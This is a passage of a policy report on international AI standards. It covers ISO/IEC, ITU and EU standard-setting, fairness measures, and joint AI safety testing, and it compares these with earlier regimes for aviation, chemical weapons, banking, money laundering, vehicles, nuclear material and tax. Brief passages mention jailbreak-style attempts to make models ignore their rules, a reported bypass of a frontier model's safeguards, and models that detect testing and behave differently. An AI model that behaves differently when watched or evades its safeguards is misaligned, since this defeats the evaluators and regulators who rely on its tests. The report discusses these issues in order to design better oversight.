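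## Can ethics and safety be written as common, testable requirements?

Vague promises, such as the Seoul commitment to transparency, let a company and its critics both claim to be right. A testable requirement leaves less room for dispute because it specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough. For AI, committees have so far agreed mostly on procedures for companies to follow, and much less on how a model should behave.

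### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO/IEC (2026) set out a six-stage procedure. Participating members, the countries that take an active part in a committee's work, have the most influence.

1. Someone, often a national standards institute, proposes a new standard. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to send experts.
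2. The experts write a working draft. They act in a personal capacity, even if a company pays their salary.
3. Members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks. The committee's chair decides when there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important group. It does not have to be unanimous.
4. All the national institutes, including those that took no part in the drafting, have 12 weeks to vote.
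5. If the committee then makes technical changes, the institutes usually vote again, for six weeks.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard within another six weeks.

A draft passes the votes in stages 4 and 5 if at least two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. As ISO explains, the second count includes countries that did not help to develop the standard, so a draft can fail even if the countries that wrote it support it. For example, if participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour and other countries vote 16 to 4 in favour, 70% of the participating members support the draft, but it fails because 13 of the 50 votes (26%) are against.

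Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China has a veto. A country's negative vote counts only if its institute gives technical reasons.

ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, although it can get one extension of up to a year. The shortest route takes about nine months, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards institute, Standard Norge. When a subject is still changing, a committee can publish a "technical specification" after fewer stages. Committees may also publish competing specifications, which could suit AI tests while nobody knows which test works best.

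### Why trade rules favour international standards

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* gives governments a reason to use them. Under the agreement, a government that regulates a product must base its regulation on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished. If the regulation follows the standard and has a purpose such as protecting health or safety, a government that challenges it has to prove that it is an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

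In 2002, the EU lost a case brought by Peru over a rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. An international food standard allowed other species, including one that Peru exported, to use the name with a qualifier such as "Pacific". The EU changed its rule after the decision.

A government can depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim, for instance because of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. For testing and approval procedures, it can also cite national security or poor infrastructure. A country with daily power cuts could reject a procedure that assumes a constant internet connection. If a departure may significantly affect trade, the government must normally notify other WTO members while it can still change its draft rule or procedure, and take their comments into account. In an emergency,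 it can act first and notify them immediately afterwards.

The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. China objected the following March that the definition of AI was too broad and that regulators should not have access to source code. The EU replied that its definition built on the OECD's, and the final law kept a limited right of access to source code.

The trade agreement covers products, so it clearly applies to a medical scanner with AI inside, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that customers use online. It also does not apply to what governments require when they buy for their own use, so the public hospital in the invented case could put its own test in a tender without relying on an ISO standard. Separate rules on government purchasing might still apply.

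The agreement also favours safety over ethics. The presumption that a regulation is acceptable applies only to aims listed in the agreement: national security, preventing deception, protecting health or safety, and protecting the environment. A government can still regulate for fairness or privacy, which are not listed, but copying an international standard on fairness would give it less legal protection than copying one on safety.

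An international standard must also come from a body that is open to at least all WTO members. Tests written only by the ten or so governments in OpenAI's proposed network would therefore probably not count until a body such as ISO adopted them. Even then, enforcement is weak because a government that loses a WTO case can often avoid a final ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019.

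### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their main standard for managing AI, in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply it, whether it is a frontier developer or a hospital. To meet the standard, the organisation must:

- decide which parts of its business and which AI systems it will cover
- adopt an AI policy and make particular people responsible for carrying it out
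- assess the risks of its AI systems, and their possible effects on individuals and society
- choose how to deal with each risk, and explain in writing which of 38 listed controls it uses and why it leaves out any others
- monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the system and correct what goes wrong.

The controls cover things such as the quality of training data, records of how a system was designed, information for users, and how responsibility is divided between a company and its suppliers.

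An outside auditor usually works in two stages, first reading the company's documents, then interviewing staff and checking records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. If a policy requires a review before every release, the auditor might pick three releases and ask to see the reviews. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard on what auditors need to know and do.

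The auditor does not have to test the model, and the company decides how much risk to accept. The vendor of the skin-cancer software might record that it has few images of dark skin, rate the risk as moderate and have a manager accept it. A good auditor might question that rating. But the standard sets no maximum number of missed melanomas, so the vendor could follow its own procedure correctly and keep its certificate.

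A frontier developer can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 and still have its safeguards bypassed, because the standard does not specify how many attacks a safeguard has to withstand. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and in June 2026 researchers at Amazon reportedly got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

A management standard is still useful. If a test reveals that a model misses melanomas on dark skin, someone at the vendor has to warn customers, fix the software and check it again after the next update. Countries can agree on such procedures without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, which probably helped ISO and IEC finish this standard before most others on AI.

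### Why the European standards are late

The EU's AI Act gives developers of high-risk systems broad duties, such as making a system accurate enough for its purpose and letting people oversee it. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the duties in the Act that the standard covers.

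In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They missed the deadline and later aimed to finish by the end of 2026. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach a public vote.

The work was late for several reasons. The Commission asked for the standards more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts started from a text that was still changing. Many were taking time away from other jobs. The experts also had to reach consensus on subjects that product standards had rarely covered, such as protecting fundamental rights. The EU's highest court treats such standards as part of EU law, which gives the Commission good reason to check them closely.

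The committee also could not simply copy the international standards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that these mostly deal with risks to an organisation and its objectives, whereas the Act deals with risks to people. For example, a bank might regard an occasional discrimination claim as a small cost of doing business, but the Act focuses on the harm to the person wrongly refused a loan.

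In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication without the usual final vote if the public vote succeeded. This could save months, but it gives national institutes, trade unions and patients' groups fewer chances to object. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, giving the missing standards as its main reason. The EU had agreed on its goals for AI systems well before its experts could agree on how to check whether systems met them.

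### The ITU's benchmark

The ITU has gone further than ISO and IEC towards a common test of the models themselves. Its recommendation F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), describes a benchmark (a set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers) for foundation models. These models are trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks.

The benchmark described on ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* page covers six areas: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Its questions vary in difficulty and include multiple-choice and subjective ones. Software or people can score the answers.

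ITU records show that work on the benchmark was registered in June 2024 and that members approved the benchmark on 16 March 2025 under the ITU's faster procedure. Once a group of experts has agreed a text, members have four weeks to comment, and it passes without a formal vote if nobody raises a serious problem. The ITU reserves this procedure for texts without policy or regulatory implications.

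None of the benchmark's section headings mentions fairness, privacy or dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. A model could score very well on knowledge and reasoning and be more dangerous because of it. A broader recommendation, F.748.77, approved in December 2025, adds security to the criteria. Buyers could use these documents to compare how capable and reliable two models are, but they would need other tests to find out whether either is safe for a particular use.

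Stokel-Walker reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, leads work to turn F.748.44 into a working test system. The system's backers call it global public infrastructure, and in July 2026 they launched an international initiative in Geneva to develop it with others. According to its agenda in Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026), a workshop there the same week was an "open, exploratory discussion", so the system was still at an early stage.

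Chinese leadership matters little when the questions are about mathematics, because the answers are the same everywhere. It would matter more if the system began to test which answers are safe. China's national security standard for generative AI, for example, treats incitement to subvert state power as a risk to test for. A chatbot that refused to criticise the government might pass such a test in Beijing but worry a regulator in Oslo. The Geneva initiative could reduce this problem by sharing questions on reasoning or reliability and letting each country choose its own on political content.

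### Two fair ways to lend money

Writing a common test for fairness is difficult even when everyone has perfect information. For example, a bank might receive 100 loan applications from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in the first group and 20 in the second, where "qualified" means they would repay the loan.

A perfect system would approve exactly those 50 and 20 people, so people in the first group would be two and a half times as likely to get a loan. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The second group's rate is two-fifths of the first's, so the perfect system would fail that check.

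The bank could instead approve 35 people from each group. It would make the same total number of loans, but it would have to refuse 15 qualified people in the first group and accept 15 unqualified people in the second.

| | Approved, first group | Approved, second group | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect predictions** | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Equal approval rates** | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 |

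A defender of the perfect system can say that it treats each applicant on the merits, and that a loan people cannot repay does not help them. Those who prefer equal rates can reply that fewer people in the second group are qualified because employers and banks shut them out for decades, and that refusing them now will keep it that way. No measurement can settle this disagreement, because it is about what the bank owes people.

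Real systems also make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Suppose a system approves 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it approves 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people, so one approved borrower in nine is unqualified. In the second it approves 16 qualified and 8 unqualified people, so one in three is unqualified. Making approvals equally reliable for both groups would mean giving up the equal error rates. Researchers proved in 2016 that this conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have the same share of qualified people or the predictions are perfect.

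Standards writers have mostly described the available measures of fairness. A 2021 ISO and IEC report on bias explains several, including equal approval rates and equal error rates, but it is a technical report, a type of document that cannot contain requirements. Wasi and colleagues accept that no single definition of fairness is correct and propose that companies state which measure they chose, its limits, and whether they had to guess which group people belonged to.

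New York City takes a similar approach to hiring software. Its 2021 law requires employers to have the software independently audited for bias and to publish a summary with the selection rates for different groups, but it does not set a pass mark.

### What happened when countries ran the same safety tests

National AI institutes have found that the result of a safety test can depend on the language and the method used. This makes safety harder to measure than it looks, even where almost everyone agrees on the aim, such as a chatbot refusing to help with a burglary. Ten members of the institutes' network, including Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US, have worked on common methods since November 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

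The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first joint test in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1. They measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They found that even small differences in how they ran a test could change the score.

Singapore and Japan led a larger exercise, the results of which were published in 2025. The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model scored the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked them.

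The safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, though the gap depended on the language and the type of harm. They were weakest against attempts to trick the models. The AI judge and the human reviewers also disagreed, and some of their disagreements depended on the language. For instance, if an answer begins with a warning and then gives the harmful instructions, one judge might count it as a refusal and another as a failure.

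The institutes concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for AI judges and clearer guidance for human judges. They did not propose a pass mark.

AI can make much worse errors in languages with less data. According to Future Ethics, the UN's scientific panel found that AI had translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and confused "antibiotics" with "insecticide" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A standard could require tests in every language in which a company offers its product. For Tigrinya, someone would first have to pay qualified people to write the test and check the answers.

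Later in 2025 the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. The institutes concentrated on how to run such tests and did not rank the models.

The number of attempts allowed shows why they had to settle the method first. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will record a 10% success rate. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts should find that the agent gets in about 65% of the time, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Neither laboratory has made an error, but only the second might conclude that the agent is dangerous. The time limit and the agent's tools may have similar effects.

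A good score on a shared test can also be misleading if the questions are public, because developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Examination boards avoid this problem by publishing the syllabus but keeping the questions secret. AI institutes could do the same if they trusted one another with the questions.

Testers also disagree about what to test. *Under the radar* (2024), by the British research group the Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes between testing a model's answers and studying its effects on the people who use it. At the time, experts had not agreed on standard methods for evaluating foundation models. The joint exercises made some progress on testing answers, but they would not reveal, for example, that busy doctors at a hospital tend to accept the software's "all clear".

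### Which requirements are ready

Countries can usually agree on how to measure something sooner than they can agree on what result is acceptable.

| Subject | What countries could standardise soon | What they have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Procedures and audits | How much risk is acceptable |
| Incidents | Definitions, levels of severity and report format | Which incidents companies must report, and to whom |
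| Energy use | Measurement for the same task on the same hardware | Any limit |
| Fairness | Approval and error rates for each group | Which groups to compare and which differences to forbid |
| Cyberattacks | Number of attempts, time limit and tools | The score at which a model is too dangerous |
| Loss of control | Terms, and a way to describe the tests used | A test that reliably predicts behaviour outside the laboratory |

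Incident reports are probably the closest to ready for a common standard. The OECD proposed a common format with 29 items in February 2025. A standard for how AI agents prove their identity online also looks promising, because the proof is useful only if other companies' systems can read it. Stokel-Walker reports that the ITU set up a group on agent identity in July 2026, backed by Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea.

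Cyberattack tests look the most promising of the requirements for frontier models, because an evaluator can see whether an agent broke into a test network without having to judge the wording of an answer. There is also interest in both China and the United States. China asked in July 2026 for a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), and two months later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common tests. But the American government's test is classified, and a detailed public test could help attackers choose a model. Governments may therefore share the method and keep the exact tasks secret.

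Tests for loss of control are much less ready to become common requirements. A model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested, and a laboratory cannot safely reproduce every situation in which a more capable model might behave differently. A common pass mark could give governments more confidence than the science supports. For now, governments could more usefully require developers to describe what they tested and let outside experts try to disprove their conclusions.

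Testable requirements are easier to write for narrow uses of AI, because the people who need the product can often say what counts as a failure. Health ministries that wanted skin-cancer software tested separately on dark skin would still have to set a minimum number of cases. Software that finds all 10 melanomas in such a test could still miss up to about a quarter of melanomas on dark skin, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it finds all 100 in a larger test, that figure falls to about 3%. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so one hospital might wait decades to collect 100 cases, but several countries could pool their cases and give every regulator the same test.

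## What earlier international rules for private industry show

Health ministries that pooled their melanoma cases to test software would be cooperating as governments have for decades in other industries. Common rules cover aircraft, chemical plants, banks and cars, and both supporters and critics of international AI standards cite them. In almost all of these industries, officials from many countries write the rules and a national authority applies them to companies. The industries differ much more in what outsiders can check and in what a government or company loses by cheating.

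### Civil aviation

Governments agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN's agency for air transport, at a conference in Chicago in 1944. ICAO adopted its first standards in 1948. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, but almost every country is now a member.

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 36 member states and adopts a standard if two-thirds of them support it. According to ICAO, all ICAO members then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority do. A state whose rules differ from the standard must tell the others. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years.

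International standards apply to companies through national law. The country where a company designs an aircraft certifies the design, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft and an EU agency certifies Airbus's. Other countries mostly rely on that work, which saves them from repeating thousands of tests but leaves them exposed if the first regulator makes a mistake. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and the EU grounded the model before the United States did, and European regulators did more of their own checking before they let it fly again.

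For its first fifty years, ICAO had no regular way to find out whether governments were applying its standards. Its members raised the problem at their assembly in 1992, and ICAO began auditing them on 1 January 1999, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. By January 2025 the audits had covered 187 states. The auditors check, for example, whether a country has an aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and an independent way to investigate accidents. ICAO stresses that they examine the government and do not directly audit airlines or manufacturers.

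Many governments do badly in audits of their aviation safety oversight. In the audits from 2022 to 2024, states answered 69% of the questions satisfactorily on average, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The average was 56% for accident investigation and 57% for fixing safety problems that the authorities already knew about. States also had ten of the programme's activities postponed.

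ICAO cannot close a country's airspace or condemn an unsafe airline (Global Issues, *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, 2021). If its auditors find a serious gap in a government's oversight, they tell every other member, and each decides how to respond. The United States and the EU take the most action. American officials judge whether a foreign government, rather than any single airline, meets ICAO's standards (FAA, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*). Airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. Costa Rica failed in 2019 and Pakistan in July 2020 (FAA, 2020).

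In June 2026 the EU had outright bans on 154 airlines, 126 of them because the authorities in 16 countries supervised them badly, according to The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026). Even a careful airline in one of those countries loses its European routes. The bans also do not guarantee quick results. That month the EU took Kyrgyzstan's airlines off the list in recognition of progress made over 20 years, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

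A similar programme for AI could check whether a country's regulator has engineers who can test a model, the legal power to inspect a developer, and a team to investigate incidents. Many countries would fail at first, since Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that few have stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention sends international inspectors into private plants. Governments began discussing a separate ban on chemical weapons in Geneva in 1968 and finished the text in 1992. The convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed it, and Israel signed but did not ratify it.

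The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. A plant that makes more than a tonne of it in a year must report this to its government, which informs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Above ten tonnes, the plant must accept international inspections, usually at 48 hours' notice. The inspectors check the plant against the company's declaration and look for signs that it has made banned chemicals or diverted legal ones.

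Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, so in the late 1980s governments and companies held practice inspections at real plants to find out what an inspector needed to see. One solution is to run the inspectors' software in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The software can then detect a nerve agent without identifying a company's secret ingredient.

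The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The main American industry association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, but American lawmakers attached conditions. The president can refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors cannot take samples out of the country for analysis.

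Before the pandemic, the inspectors visited about 240 of more than 4,000 eligible industrial sites each year. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked better for companies than for governments determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Russia, its ally, used its veto in the Security Council to end a UN investigation into who was responsible. The convention's other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

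### Bank capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum levels of capital for banks. Capital is, roughly, the money from a bank's shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The committee has no legal authority, so its accords bind nobody until its members write them into national rules.

The first accord, in 1988, required large international banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in loans to companies. It needed $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, which counted for half, and none for bonds from the governments of rich countries.

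American and British regulators wanted the rule partly because Japanese banks, which had less capital, could lend more cheaply. In January 1987 they published a joint proposal. Foreign banks could see that they might have to meet it to do business in New York and London, and the rest of the committee agreed on an accord 18 months later. Regulators from only a dozen countries wrote the accord, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. Drezner's "club" standards work this way.

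National supervisors inspect banks and can fine them or restrict their business, but a government that weakens the Basel accord faces only criticism. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and no penalty followed. The committee agreed its most recent large package in 2017, but the EU did not apply most of it until January 2025. In 2024, after banks objected, American regulators said they would soften their version.

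From 2004 the Basel Committee let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. When it later asked banks to assess the same imaginary set of loans, their estimates differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. Some banks could therefore meet the same minimum ratio much more easily than others. AI developers that test their own models against their own thresholds have at least as much room to make a standard easier to meet.

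### Money laundering

G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989, and it published 40 recommendations nine months later. They ask governments to make banks check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments, but they are not a treaty. FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the recommendations, most of them through regional groups.

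Officials from other countries visit each government, read its laws and judge whether they work in practice. Since 2000 FATF has also published lists of the places that do worst. It put 23 places on its first list, including Russia and Israel, and all had improved enough to be removed by 2006.

Governments fear the lists because banks in places like London or New York may demand more paperwork from customers in a listed country, or drop them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being on the milder "grey list" reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The exact figure is uncertain because countries on the list often have other problems that put investors off.

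It is much less clear that the rules reduce crime. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of the money criminals laundered through the financial system, even though governments had passed the laws and banks had hired the staff. The rules have also hurt people they were not aimed at, such as charities and small money-transfer firms whose banks decided serving them was not worth the trouble. An AI standard could fail in the same way if regulators counted policies and certificates and nobody measured harm.

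### UN vehicle rules and driverless cars

Two UN agreements cover the safety of cars. Under the first, from 1958, a manufacturer takes a new model or part to an authority in one member country, which grants "type approval" if the model or part passes the tests in the relevant UN regulation. The agreement's revised text (United Nations, 2016) obliges other members that apply the regulation to accept this approval "without requiring any further testing", an arrangement known as mutual recognition.

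If a member finds that an approved product does not meet the technical requirements, it tells the country that issued the approval. That country must get the fault fixed, normally within three months, or withdraw the approval. Other members can ban sales in the meantime. Each member chooses which UN regulations to apply and can stop applying one with a year's notice.

The United States does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government can test them afterwards and order recalls. *Harmonisierung von Zulassungsvoraussetzungen*, from the German car industry association VDA, says this rules out American membership of the 1958 agreement. That may be a little too strong, because the agreement mentions self-certification as an alternative and Australia belongs to it without issuing type approvals. But as a member, the United States would have to accept foreign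 approvals under any UN regulation it chose to apply. It belongs instead to the second agreement, from 1998, under which countries write common technical rules without promising to accept one another's approvals.

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted the same rules for automated driving under both agreements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces the record of the vote under the 1998 agreement. The United States, China, the EU, Russia and eight others voted in favour, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

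These are common safety rules for AI built by private companies. The Trump administration voted for them three months before it told the Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI, and American officials helped chair the group that wrote them. The vote was easier because it did not oblige the United States to change its law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, says that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules, and to explain in writing if it cannot.

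Under the new rules, a manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system that covers the car's whole life, with internal and outside audits
- test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is realistic
- describe the conditions the system can handle, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light
- present a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk
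- record data in the car, monitor its performance on the road and report safety problems to the authorities.

Under the UN rules, an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the regulator judges whether the evidence shows this, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set no maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that American vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, so the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text. China also wants more detail and is writing mandatory national standards that build on the UN rules, with stricter instructions on training users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

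A flexible test helped countries agree, but it could strain mutual recognition because two regulators might read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer could apply to the regulator it expects to be more lenient, and the other country would have to accept the approval unless it could show that the car broke the rules.

The work took about a decade. Canada's delegate traced its start to around 2016, according to a January 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Governments set up a dedicated working party in 2018, and the drafters met 35 times in the last two years. The version with mutual recognition is still not in force. In a legal notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object. More than a fifth of the agreement's 62 parties, or at least 13, would have to object to block it. François Guichard,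 the working party's secretary, expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

In The Star's *UN* (2024), Guichard said that rules for cars are normally settled before a technology arrives, as they were for electric vehicles. Robotaxis, however, arrived before the international rules. The Korea Herald cites an estimate that robotaxi companies in China and the United States had 8,000 vehicles in 2025, all running under national or local rules. The drafters already plan at least two rounds of changes, with final proposals due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

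Driverless cars were a relatively easy kind of AI to agree on rules for. Most countries already had a vehicle regulator, manufacturers wanted one set of tests, and crashes are easy to see. Regulators can also compare a driverless car with a human driver. They have no similar comparison for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so what counts as "unreasonable risk" in a safety case for such a model would be much more open to argument.

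### Nuclear material and company tax

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its safety experts publish standards for power stations. These standards are mostly advisory, and national regulators license the plants.

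Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the AI institution he wants to the IAEA, presumably thinking of its inspectors. The inspectors became much more important after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and required most of its members to accept them. They measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency can report a country to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

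India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency on the same terms would have the least access in those two countries, where access would matter most.

Governments negotiated the OECD's minimum tax because they feared undercutting one another on tax rates. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there, and its home country can collect roughly another €10 million. If the home country does not, other countries where the company operates can, so a tax haven gains little by staying out.

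The rules began to apply in 2024, about five years after the OECD started consulting on them. The US Congress never passed them, and Trump withdrew from the deal on his first day back in office in January 2025. The former OECD official writes in IPS Journal that the effort then unravelled. The EU, Britain and Japan still apply the tax. But after members of Congress proposed extra taxes on countries that used the rules against American companies, the other G7 governments agreed to exempt those companies from the main parts. The rules could deal well with a small country that refused to take part, but not with the United States.

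### How long the rules took

| Rules | Who writes them | What outsiders check | What a breach can cost | Who stayed out | From proposal to working rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | ICAO's Council | National regulators | Air routes to the US and EU | Soviet Union, until 1970 | 1944 to 1948, with regular audits from 1999 |
| Chemical weapons | Governments, by treaty | Plants and their records | Voting rights; trade for non-members | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | 1968 to 1997 |
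| Bank capital | Central banks and supervisors | National rules and banks' accounts | Criticism for a state; fines or limits for a bank | Most countries had no part in writing it, but many copied it | 1987 to 1992 |
| Money laundering | FATF's members | National laws and how well they work | A place on a public list | Few openly; Iran and North Korea are blacklisted | 1989 to 1990, with public lists from 2000 |
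| Automated driving | UN vehicle forum | Safety cases, tests and data | Loss of approval | US, China and Canada are outside mutual recognition | About 2016 to 2027 (expected) |
| Nuclear material | Governments and the IAEA | Material and sites | A report to the Security Council | India, Israel, Pakistan | 1953 to the early 1970s |
| Minimum tax | Governments, through the OECD | Company accounts | Another country collects the tax | US | 2019 to 2024 |

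Governments often agreed on rules fairly quickly but took much longer to start checking whether other governments followed them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issued its recommendations within a year of its founding but took another decade to name the countries that ignored them. International aviation standards existed for more than fifty years before regular audits began.

Several of these systems also became stricter only after a failure. The Basel Committee was set up after a German bank collapsed in 1974, and it raised its capital requirements after the 2008 financial crisis. The IAEA gained wider inspection rights in 1997, after Iraq hid a weapons programme from its inspectors.

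### What an inspector of AI could see

An inspector can weigh plutonium and identify a nerve agent in a sample. The nearest equivalents to these materials in AI are chips and electricity. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide, and an inspector could count the chips in it. But companies also use the same chips to answer ordinary customers' questions, and counting them does not reveal what a model can do.

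Testing the AI model itself is closer to how bank supervisors review a bank's risk calculations. The evidence comes largely from the company, and an AI model, unlike a chemical, may behave differently when tested.

The chemical inspectors' blinded software is worth copying. An AI inspector could run a secret set of tests on the developer's own computers and leave with only the scores. If both sides could trust the equipment, the developer would not have to hand over the model's weights and the inspector would not have to reveal the tests in advance. This would protect trade secrets reasonably well, but it would not help with a model the developer had failed to declare.

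### How many companies matter

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, so two regulators do much of the checking that other countries rely on. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, so in principle American and Chinese regulators could check most of the models that matter. The 737 MAX shows why other countries would still want to be able to check models themselves.

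The comparison with aircraft fails for models that anyone can download. An airline needs approval to make a major change to a plane, but thousands of people can retrain a downloaded model and remove its safeguards, often without telling anyone. Chemical inspectors also have too many plants to check, so they set minimum quantities and choose which plants to visit. A minimum quantity would not work for model files, because one copy is enough to make more.

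Companies that use AI are more like the banks that follow the money-laundering rules. There are too many for an international body to inspect, so it would have to judge whether each government properly supervises its own hospitals, lenders and employers. Most of these businesses already have a regulator, so AI rules would have a better starting point than money-laundering rules did in 1989, when many countries had nobody responsible for the problem.

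### Whether governments want the same result

No government wants planes to crash, and airlines gain nothing from crashes. Governments' interests are almost as closely aligned on software that detects skin cancer, since none of them benefits when a patient dies because it missed a melanoma. They may still disagree about cost or how accurate the software must be to pass.

Frontier models are closer to the nuclear case. A government may want other countries' models to be unable to attack computer networks while wanting that ability for its own intelligence agency. Governments overcame a similar conflict when they negotiated the chemical weapons treaty, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and most armed forces no longer thought such weapons were very useful. The US and Chinese governments, however, still see AI as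 very useful.

International rules on bank capital are a more hopeful precedent. Regulators wanted safer banks but feared that their own banks would lose business if other countries didn't also tighten their rules. AI developers raise the same concern about slowing down. That fear became a reason to agree once the United States and Britain could set terms for foreign banks operating in New York and London. Neither the United States nor China has that much power over the other's AI companies, because those companies have a very large market at home.

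### Whether exclusion is a credible threat

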